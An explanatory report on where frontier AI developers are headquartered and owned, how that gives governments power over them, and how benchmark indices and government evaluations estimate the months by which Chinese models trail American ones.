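# Where frontier AI developers are based, and the US–China question in AI governance

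## What is a frontier AI developer, and what does it mean to be based in a country?

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. These models write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The best known are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models some months behind. AI governance (the laws, agreements and company commitments that steer how people build and use these systems) therefore depends heavily on what the US and Chinese governments are able and willing to do. However, the criteria for calling a company "American" or "Chinese" are less settled than this summary suggests.

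### The basic terms

A frontier developer trains its own models. A company that downloads someone else's model and adapts it to legal work is not a frontier developer, and neither is a cloud company that only resells access. The developer decides what goes into a model and when to release it, and everyone who adapts, resells or uses the model works with the result.

"Frontier" can refer to a model's capability or to the computing power used to train it. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top ten by training compute at its release, while Epoch AI's guide to the fields of its model database sets the cutoff at the top five. Capability is the better test for governance, and a model trained with more compute is not always more capable. By Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative, xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train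 in 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5 took less than a seventh as many. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored higher.

Compute is the computing power that a developer uses to train or run a model. The usual units are chips or operations (FLOP, each a single piece of arithmetic). Developers often don't publish the figure, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI gives the example of Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. It has 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 2 trillion tokens (fragments of text). At roughly six operations per parameter per token, training took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Meta also reported 1.72 million chip-hours, which at 40% of the chips' peak speed gives a similar figure of 7.7 × 10²³. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, from the same year, took about 25 times as much compute.

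An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters others can download and run on their own machines, sometimes under a licence that forbids certain uses. A closed model stays on computers that its developer owns or rents, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface. Some companies offer both kinds. OpenAI sells access to GPT-5 and has released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, while Alibaba sells access to Qwen3-Max and has released the weights of Qwen3-235B. A government can order a company to switch off a closed model or refuse customers in some country, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have copied it.

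Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker model's developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions and trains on the answers. This does not require access to the stronger model's parameters, so keeping a model closed makes distillation harder but not impossible.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Claims about who leads need a common measure, and a single benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) doesn't remain useful for long because models soon score near 100% on it. According to Epoch AI's overview, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one number per model, using a method from educational testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))). A model whose capability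 equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast the expected score changes around that point. For example, on two benchmarks of equal difficulty, a rise from 140 to 150 on the index lifts the expected score from 39% to 59% where the slope is shallow (WeirdML) and from 25% to 72% where it is steep (ARC-AGI). Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the models' benchmark scores, so a benchmark counts as hard if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. Epoch then rescales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

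A single score cannot capture all of a model's capabilities, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index. In their data, Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that uses images, while Gemini models scored higher than predicted on the image benchmark. Google DeepMind funded the paper, and two of its five authors work there. This is relevant to Google DeepMind's place in the ranking, although Epoch owns the index and publishes the code.

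The scores also change after publication, because each new result changes the joint estimate. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released in December 2025, scored 144.6 in an early Epoch AI table and 146.5 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. The frontier has recently risen by 14 points a year, so this revision equals about a month and a half of progress, and a gap of a few weeks between two developers means very little.

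A more awkward problem is that the index may understate the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them harder for benchmarks. Chinese developers release many of their strongest models openly, so the index could also overstate how capable Chinese models are.

The scale itself is also in dispute. Epoch holds that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. A forum post, *General capability*, objects that the size of a step comes from the modelling assumptions, much as the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 is not really the same increment as the step from 115 to 130. The objection seems right, but it matters less for comparisons of when models reached a given score. The claim that a Chinese model reached in July the score an American model reached in January depends only on the order of the scores.

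### What "based in" can mean

A company's base could mean the country where it is incorporated, where it has its head office, where its researchers work, where its data centres are, where its owner is based, or where its chips were designed and made. For a frontier developer, these are often different countries, and each criterion gives a government a different kind of power over the company.

Datasets assign countries by convention. Epoch AI records the country or countries associated with the developing organisation. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) uses the location of the primary organisation with which a system's authors are affiliated. Either rule is adequate for counting models, but a government that wants to act also needs to know who owns the organisation and where its computers are, which neither rule takes into account.

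Incorporation and a head office give a government the most power over a company. The government can write rules for how the company trains and tests its models, and those rules can apply long before the models go on sale. It can also subpoena the company, compelling it under threat of penalty to hand over documents or send its executives to testify. An American subpoena can extend to documents that the company controls but keeps abroad. If a company is incorporated in one place and has its head office in another, the place of incorporation mostly determines the duties of its directors and shareholders, and the location of the head office determines where inspectors can visit in person.

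The country where researchers work sets their employment law, visa rules and whistleblower protections. It can also apply export controls to knowledge, requiring a licence before listed goods, software or services may go to certain countries or buyers. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. But hosting a laboratory does not give a government control over what a foreign parent company does with the laboratory's results.

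Data centres are physical, so they are hard to hide. The host country can grant or refuse planning permission and electricity, send in inspectors, and order the machines to be shut down in an emergency. This power is limited because the developer can usually run the same model in another country.

Ownership matters most when it changes. Many governments can review and block foreign purchases of sensitive companies, and the United States has a standing committee for this purpose. After a sale, the new owner's government can give orders to the parent company, while the old home country keeps authority only over the local subsidiary.

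A government can use controls on chips to influence developers with which it has no other connection. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, a Taiwanese company makes them, and a Dutch company builds the most advanced machines for making them, so each of the three governments can require licences for what its companies supply. The United States also claims authority over chips made abroad with American software or tools, and it uses that authority against Chinese developers.

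A government with none of these can still regulate what companies sell to its own people. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places duties on any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The ultimate sanction is exclusion from the market. The strength of that sanction depends on the size of the market, and a developer that finds the conditions too burdensome can choose not to sell there.

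### Google DeepMind, a company with two homes

Demis Hassabis and two co-founders started DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it four years later for a reported $650 million, according to AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its own research team in California, to form Google DeepMind, which still has its head office in London. Companies House, the British company register, lists DeepMind Holdings Limited, another English company, as the only active controlling owner of DeepMind Technologies Limited. Alphabet, Google's parent company in Mountain View, California, is further up the ownership chain.

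DeepMind looks less British when judged by its income and intellectual property. In its accounts for 2019, it reported that its turnover consisted of payments from other group companies for research and development, which rose from £103 million in 2018 to £266 million in 2019. It also transferred intellectual property to another group company in October 2019. Its accounts for 2024 describe it as developing AI capabilities for the rest of the group and list its reliance on other group companies for talent as a business risk.

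Day-to-day authority has also shifted towards California. In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over, leads Gemini's development and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (9to5Google, 2026). Reuters reported in 2025 that Kavukcuoglu would move from London to California (*Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development*).

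Britain can regulate the London company, demand its records, inspect its offices and set conditions for selling Gemini to British customers. It has no evident way to stop Alphabet from releasing Gemini elsewhere or moving the research to California. Blocking the 2014 sale was its best chance to keep that power. British ministers can now stop a purchase of a sensitive company or a transfer of its intellectual property under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, but the Act applies only to deals from November 2020 onwards, so it does not cover the 2014 sale or the 2019 transfer. The United States can subpoena Alphabet, require licences for its exports and block a foreign purchase of the company.

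Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. That fairly describes where the work happens, but "American" more accurately describes who can give orders to the people in charge. Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 each took first place on the index at release, so the headline claim that every frontier model came out of the United States holds only if Google DeepMind counts as American. None of the models that led the index is Chinese under any way of counting.

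### Why these addresses matter elsewhere

According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, "a handful" of organisations build the most powerful systems. In Epoch AI's data, every model that took first place on the index from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. People in nearly every country use these companies' products, and an accident or misuse could harm people who never bought one.

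Much of what could go wrong also happens before any sale. A thief may copy a model's parameters, a model may cause damage during a test, or a company may keep its most capable system for its own use. Market rules do not help much at that stage, because no product is on the market yet. A government needs power over the developer, its data centres or its chips. Most governments have no such power, or have it only over a supplier. They can keep a closed model out of their market, but they can hardly do even that with an open-weight model that anyone can download. To influence how developers train and test either kind, they have to persuade the governments that have this power, or control something that the developers need.

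## Which frontier developers are based where?

Five American companies and eight Chinese ones train nearly all the models at or near the frontier in late 2026. Developers in France, South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates also train their own general-purpose models, but these are well behind on the available scores.

| Developer | Head office | Owner | Newest flagship (2026) | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
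| OpenAI | San Francisco | OpenAI Foundation (a non-profit that controls the board), Microsoft, other investors | GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Closed |
| Anthropic | San Francisco | Founders, staff and investors, including Amazon and Google | Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | Closed |
| Google DeepMind | London; parent in Mountain View | Alphabet | Gemini 4 Carbon (November) | Closed |
| Meta | Menlo Park | Public company, controlled by Mark Zuckerberg | Muse Wonder (by November) | Closed |
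| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Palo Alto | SpaceX | Grok 4.7 (by November) | Closed |
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | Founder Liang Wenfeng and investors | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | Open |
| Alibaba | Hangzhou | Public company | Qwen4-Max (November) | Closed; many smaller models open |
| Moonshot | Beijing | Private investors, including Alibaba | Kimi K3.1 Pro (by November) | Kimi K3 open |
| Z.ai | Beijing | Public company | GLM-5.3 (by September) | Open |
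| ByteDance | Beijing | Founders, staff and private investors | Doubao series | Closed |
| Xiaomi | Beijing | Public company | MiMo-V2.6-Pro (September) | Open |
| MiniMax | Shanghai | Public company | MiniMax-M3 (June) | M2 series open |
| Tencent | Shenzhen | Public company | Hy4 (by November) | Some models open |
| Mistral | Paris | Private investors | Mistral Large 4 preview (October) | Some models open |
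| LG AI Research | Seoul | LG group | EXAONE series | Some models open |
| Naver | Seongnam | Public company | HyperCLOVA X series | Some models open |
| Cohere | Toronto | Private investors | Command A+ | Some models open |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Abu Dhabi | Government of Abu Dhabi | Falcon series | Open |

The information on November releases comes from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the companies' own announcements. A company's newest model is not always its flagship. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) describes Carbon as the company's most powerful model, although a faster one, Gemini 4 Neon, came out eight days later. The entries for Z.ai and MiniMax are the most likely to be out of date because Chinese developers release new versions so often (Z.ai released three between February and June 2026).

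All five American flagship models are closed. Meta used to be the exception, and its Llama 3.1-405B, which anyone could download in July 2024, came within about a point of the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most of the Chinese developers still publish the weights of strong models, but Alibaba sells Qwen4-Max only through its own service.

There are fewer independent owners than developers, because Google holds a stake in Anthropic and Alibaba holds one in Moonshot.

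### The cities

The American frontier developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Google's parent company, all have their head offices in the San Francisco Bay Area, within about 60 kilometres of one another. Stanford and Berkeley, which are among the universities that produced the largest numbers of notable AI models over the past decade, are in the same area. California received more than three-quarters of American private AI investment in 2025 (The Next Web, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon also train models, from the Seattle area, but not at the frontier. Amazon's Nova Pro, for example, scored about 13 points below the ECI record when it came out in December 2024.

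The Chinese developers are based in four cities. Beijing has the most, with Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Xiaomi. DeepSeek and Alibaba are in Hangzhou, MiniMax is in Shanghai, and Tencent is in Shenzhen. Epoch AI also credits two Beijing universities as co-developers, Tsinghua University on Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Peking University on an early DeepSeek coding model.

Nearly every company that has led the field is headquartered in California, so a single state legislature can write rules for them.

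### Who has held the top score

The simplest way to see how these companies rank is to check whose model had the highest ECI score at each point since GPT-4.

| Released | Model | Developer | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.2 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.5 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.6 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.8 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.0 |
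| September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 144.6 |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.5 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.3 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.1 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 |
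| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 167 |

The scores are from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, except for GPT-6 Astra's, which Epoch published later that month. Epoch lists record scores separately for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and for other models. When the two lists are combined, every record from o1-mini onwards belongs to a reasoning model.

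Of the 19 models that have held the record, 14 came from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and two from Google DeepMind. Leads have become short. GPT-4 stayed on top for about a year, and the next longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive* reports a median lead of about seven weeks.

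Many of these changes at the top are so small that the order of the three companies is uncertain at several dates. Claude 3 Opus, for example, passed GPT-4 by a third of a point, but Epoch's 90% interval for its score ran from 122 to 129. It is more certain that no Chinese model has held the record. The closest at release was Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking in July 2025, which fell 2.7 points short, though its interval slightly overlapped the record holder's.

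Only three American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have held the record in Epoch's data. Meta and xAI never have, though xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.6 points in July 2025. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only American developers with models ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which scored a fraction of a point above Google's best model.

The list also has two gaps. First, Epoch's table contains no models from ByteDance, Tencent or Xiaomi, so it could miss a strong model from one of them, though nothing in other rankings suggests that any of them would have taken first place. Second, the index dates a model from its release, and companies can have better models in-house. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't open it to developers until April 2025. The index therefore listed o1 as the record holder until Gemini 2.5 Pro came out at the end of March. DeepSeek-R1,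 released in January, appeared to be three points behind the frontier, but OpenAI had already shown a model stronger than o1. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens, or whether it happens as much at Chinese companies.

Some models are available only to certain users. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and TecAdmin reports that only vetted organisations and some corporate customers can use it. Public rankings therefore understate what a developer's most trusted customers can do with its models.

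### How many notable models each country produces

Only one model can hold a record at a time, so a record doesn't show how many capable developers are behind the leader. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes a yearly count of "notable" models by country, and two versions of the 2025 count are in circulation. The first edition of the relevant chapter, *Research and Development* (2026), lists 50 American models, 30 Chinese and 5 South Korean. The revised full report, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), lists 59, 35 and 8.

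Both editions take their models from Epoch AI's database, but the first used a copy from 12 February 2026 and the revision used one from 22 April. Epoch keeps adding models, including old ones, and Stanford warns in a footnote that its totals change for this reason. New entries can't explain the whole increase, because the full list grew by only seven models, from 95 to 102, while the three countries' counts rose by a combined 17. Epoch had probably also filled in or extended the country field for models already listed.

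The figures to use are 59 and 35, which rest on the later data and now also appear in the web version of Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). The ratio is about 1.7 to one either way, so the choice makes little difference to the comparison.

The version of the data matters more for trends. Working from the first edition, The Next Web reported that China's count had doubled from 15 to 30 in a year. The 15 seems to come from the previous year's edition, before Epoch had added more 2024 models. Stanford compared both years in the same copy of the database and found that the number of new notable models fell in every major region in 2025.

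A model counts as notable if it advanced the state of the art, has historical significance or attracted many citations. Epoch's staff choose the models by hand, and Stanford says the result is not a census. The count is also a poor guide to who is at the frontier. Alibaba has 11 notable models for 2025 and Anthropic has 7, although Anthropic has held the ECI record three times and Alibaba never has. The University of Illinois has three, as many as Moonshot. The count is better read as a measure of how much AI development of some importance a country does, and by that measure China's position looks considerably stronger than it does in the list of record holders.

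Stanford credits a model to a country if at least one author works at an institution there, so one model can count for two countries. Yet Britain has only one model for 2025, while Google, which includes DeepMind in Stanford's count, has 14. Stanford must therefore be counting nearly all of Google DeepMind's models as American only, unlike in Epoch's ECI data.

### The Artificial Analysis index by country

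Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. The best score from each country gives a snapshot that includes some developers missing from Epoch's table.

| Country | Best model in the snapshot | Score | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | Late September |
| China (open-weight models) | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | about 46 | Late September |
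| France | Mistral Large 4 preview | 38 | October |

Xiaomi itself cites the Chinese score in a comparison of open-weight models only, which puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 one point behind and Kimi K3 two points behind. A closed Chinese model may have scored higher than all of them, in which case the true gap is smaller than 12 points.

Scores on this index are comparable only within one version, because a revision can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) re-anchored the scale for two of the component tests and stopped marking slow but correct programs as failures in a third. Version 4.3 followed on 7 September, before any of the scores in the table, so the three scores should be on the same scale unless there was another revision before Mistral's.

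The ranking of companies is less clear-cut than the ranking of countries. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, followed by Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. Moonshot and Z.ai, both Chinese, were ahead of Google, which had topped the ECI ten months earlier.

The September snapshot leaves out Google's Gemini 4 models, which were released later. Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, has more recent rankings. In the one for the last week of November, as reported in ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google had the first three places, Meta the fourth and Anthropic the other six in the top ten. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3, was 22nd, with a score of 1,488 to the leader's 1,527. By the usual formula for such ratings, that 39-point gap means users would prefer the leader about 56% of the time. In Arena's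 separate ranking for building web pages, Qwen4-Max came ninth, just behind three OpenAI models.

Votes measure what people like, not how well a model can solve hard problems. OpenAI had no model in the overall top ten that week, yet few people would conclude that it was no longer a frontier developer.

### Developers outside the two countries

Mistral is the clearest case of a developer that once kept up. In July 2024 its Large 2 scored 127.5 on the ECI, three and a half months after an American model first reached that level. In April 2026 its Medium 3.5 scored 142.5, about the same as o1 in December 2024, so the gap had grown to 16 months. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Medium 3.5 is not Mistral's top model. But the Large 4 preview's 38 points, eight behind the best Chinese open-weight model, still suggest that Mistral is well behind.

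Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* describes Mistral as Europe's best answer to the American and Chinese companies, and says it appeals to European firms that don't want to give their data to American ones. Mistral could do well with those customers without being a frontier developer. Stanford counted two notable models from all of Europe in 2025, one from France and one from Britain.

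South Korea comes third in Stanford's count with eight models, four of them from LG AI Research. Axios reports that Naver's HyperCLOVA X is tuned for the Korean market. Stanford's count shows that South Korea has an active industry but doesn't measure how close it is to the frontier, and neither LG AI Research nor Naver appears in Epoch's ECI table.

Canada's Cohere targets similar customers to Mistral, selling models that companies can run privately. Axios calls it a direct competitor of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is true in the sense that it competes with them for contracts. Its deal with Aleph Alpha, a German developer, extends its business to Europe. Canada had one notable model in 2025.

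The Technology Innovation Institute, the Gulf's best-known entrant, came closest to the frontier in September 2023, when its Falcon-180B scored 111.7 against GPT-4's 126.2. Its later entry in Epoch's table, a small model from 2024, scored lower. Axios reports that the current Falcon models are built mainly for reasoning and for running on small devices.

Google DeepMind is based in Britain but owned by Google, and there is very little frontier AI development under British ownership. The most recent model from a British-owned developer in Epoch's table is Stability AI's Stable Beluga 2, from July 2023, which was adapted from Meta's Llama 2.

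Japan's Sakana AI claims that its Fugu Ultra performs at the level of Anthropic's Mythos, but Axios reports that the system uses American companies' models as interchangeable parts. If the claim is correct, Sakana sells frontier capability without being a frontier developer, and its product depends on American companies continuing to supply those models.

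## How far behind American developers are Chinese developers?

On most broad tests, the best Chinese models of 2026 have been about four to eight months behind the best American ones. Some estimates are as low as a couple of weeks, and one projection from late November goes up to nine months. Much of the disagreement comes from what people choose to test and how they convert score differences into time.

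The lag is the time between an American model reaching some level of capability and the first Chinese model reaching it. Because it is based on past results, it can be quite different from a forecast of how long Chinese developers will take to match today's best American model.

### Estimates of overall capability

Epoch AI's estimate covers the longest period. Epoch compared the best Chinese and American scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for each day from 2023 to the end of 2025. It measured the lag on each day as the time since the best American score was no higher than that day's best Chinese score, counting scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. By the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was more than eight months old.

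The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI models for the US government. In May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). It ran the model on nine benchmarks in five areas: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Like the ECI, CAISI's method estimates model capability and task difficulty together, but it assumes that the odds of success rise with capability at the same rate on every task. A 400-point lead on its scale means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. V4 Pro should succeed about 7% of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. Its overall level was close to that of GPT-5, released in August 2025.

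According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. The individual scores show how both claims could arise.

| Benchmark | Test of | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | School mathematics | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
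| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | no result | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |

Every model scores near the maximum on school mathematics, so that test reveals little difference between them. The large gaps are in abstract reasoning, hacking and long programming tasks. The abstract reasoning test, ARC-AGI-2, is particularly hard to prepare for because the ARC Prize Foundation doesn't publish the tasks in the set CAISI used, though a few outside organisations may have seen them. V4 Pro scored 46%, 33 points below GPT-5.5. CAISI averaged the results over tasks, which differs from the official scoring, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those on the foundation's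 leaderboard.

Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed that model, released in June, level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. Chinese developers may have gained ground between the two evaluations, but CAISI had also changed the tests. The July results exclude abstract reasoning, on which V4 Pro had done badly. CAISI also used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics benchmarks, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower.

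A more recent comparison by Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, since the best open models in that period were Chinese and the best closed ones were American.

Other organisations express the gap as a percentage. Stanford's AI Index researchers called the gap "effectively closed" in March 2026, when the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence reported a gap of 3% on LiveBench, another set of tests, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

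### Estimates for cybersecurity

Governments test hacking ability more closely than most other skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has used two kinds of test to measure how far open-weight models lag in hacking. One is a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, each needing a specific skill such as reverse engineering or cryptography, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. In the other, models attack simulated networks over many steps. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on the short tasks, but only Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on the networks. UK AISI therefore put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

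CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber capability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which agrees with the lower end of the British range. In October 2026, Epoch put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5 on an index of cyber capability. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes this figure more loosely as a gap in intelligence. The same article cites an estimate from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September.

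| Estimate by | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models on the ECI | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Data to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on the ECI | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
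| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open-weight models | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

### What a lead of 2.7% means

Stanford's percentage comes from Arena's ratings, which are based on users' votes. If the best American model is rated 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,449, the usual formula gives the American model an expected vote share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−54/400)), or about 58%. Equally popular models would get 50% each, so the lead is modest.

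The same lead is 3.6% of the leader's rating. Stanford's 2.7% must therefore come from a different pair of ratings, about 40 points apart, which would give the leader 56% of the votes. However, these percentages depend on the zero point of Arena's scale, which is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave all of Arena's predictions unchanged but reduce the 54-point lead to 2.2%, while subtracting 1,000 would increase it to 10.7%. A figure of 2.7% is therefore no evidence that the gap has closed. The share of votes is more meaningful, though many everyday questions are easy enough for both models to answer well.

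The LiveBench percentage is better founded, because a score of zero there means a model got nothing right. But it still makes the gap look small. V4.1 Flash lost 18.9 of 100 points and Anthropic's model lost 16.6, so the Chinese model lost about 14% more. As models approach the maximum, the difference between any two scores has to shrink, whether or not the weaker developer is catching up on harder work.

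### How the same gap can be four months or seven

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so an 8-point gap should equal about seven months, but Epoch puts it at four.

The main reason is that Epoch AI has a lenient rule for what counts as catching up. Epoch recalculates its scores many times, each time with a random resample of the benchmark results. If an open model beats an older frontier model in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch counts the two as level. An open model can therefore count as level with a closed one that scores somewhat higher. Epoch reports that the average lag would be six months if it required the open model's main score to be strictly higher.

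The rest of the difference probably arises because the frontier rises in steps. In April 2026, for example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scored 151.6. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The gap was then 7.8 points, or 6.6 months at 14 points a year. Matching the models by date gives a lag of just over five months, because the American record was last at or below 151.6 on 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. If the lenient rule also counts K2.6 as level with Gemini 3 Pro, the date moves to 10 December, the day before GPT-5.2 Pro came out, and the lag falls to less than four and a half months.

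Six months is a fairer summary of this period than four. Under the lenient rule, noisier scores make it easier for a weaker model to count as level with a stronger one, which shortens the estimated lag.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to release the weights by 27 July. It was by far the largest open-weight model yet. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, compares it with the newest American models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog analysis by scaling01 (2026), found that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Those three models were 7 to 49 days old at the time.

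Some independent results were nearly as good. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Arena's users ranked K3 above both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for front-end coding, which means building the part of a website or app that people see. In the general text ranking, K3 beat the standard version of Opus 4.8 and tied with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

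Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, claimed in the title of a report that China had caught up. He wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that the best Chinese models were six to eight months behind. The headline of the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, which quotes him, puts the new gap at a couple of weeks.

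The blogger's reply starts with Moonshot's choice of benchmarks. Twenty-four of the 35 test vision or the ability to act as an agent (to carry out a task over many steps). None tests cybersecurity, biology or long documents, and they include little serious mathematics. The Artificial Analysis index has a similar slant, giving 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. On that index, scaling01 put K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind.

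The lag was longer on the ECI. Epoch hadn't yet published a score for K3, so the blogger calculated one from the benchmarks available and got 155.5, which meant a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The calculation is rough, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. Using the American scores in Epoch's May data, those limits correspond to lags of about seven and three months, but even the upper limit was below Fable 5's score. On FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. In Epoch's own later data, K3 was still behind the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

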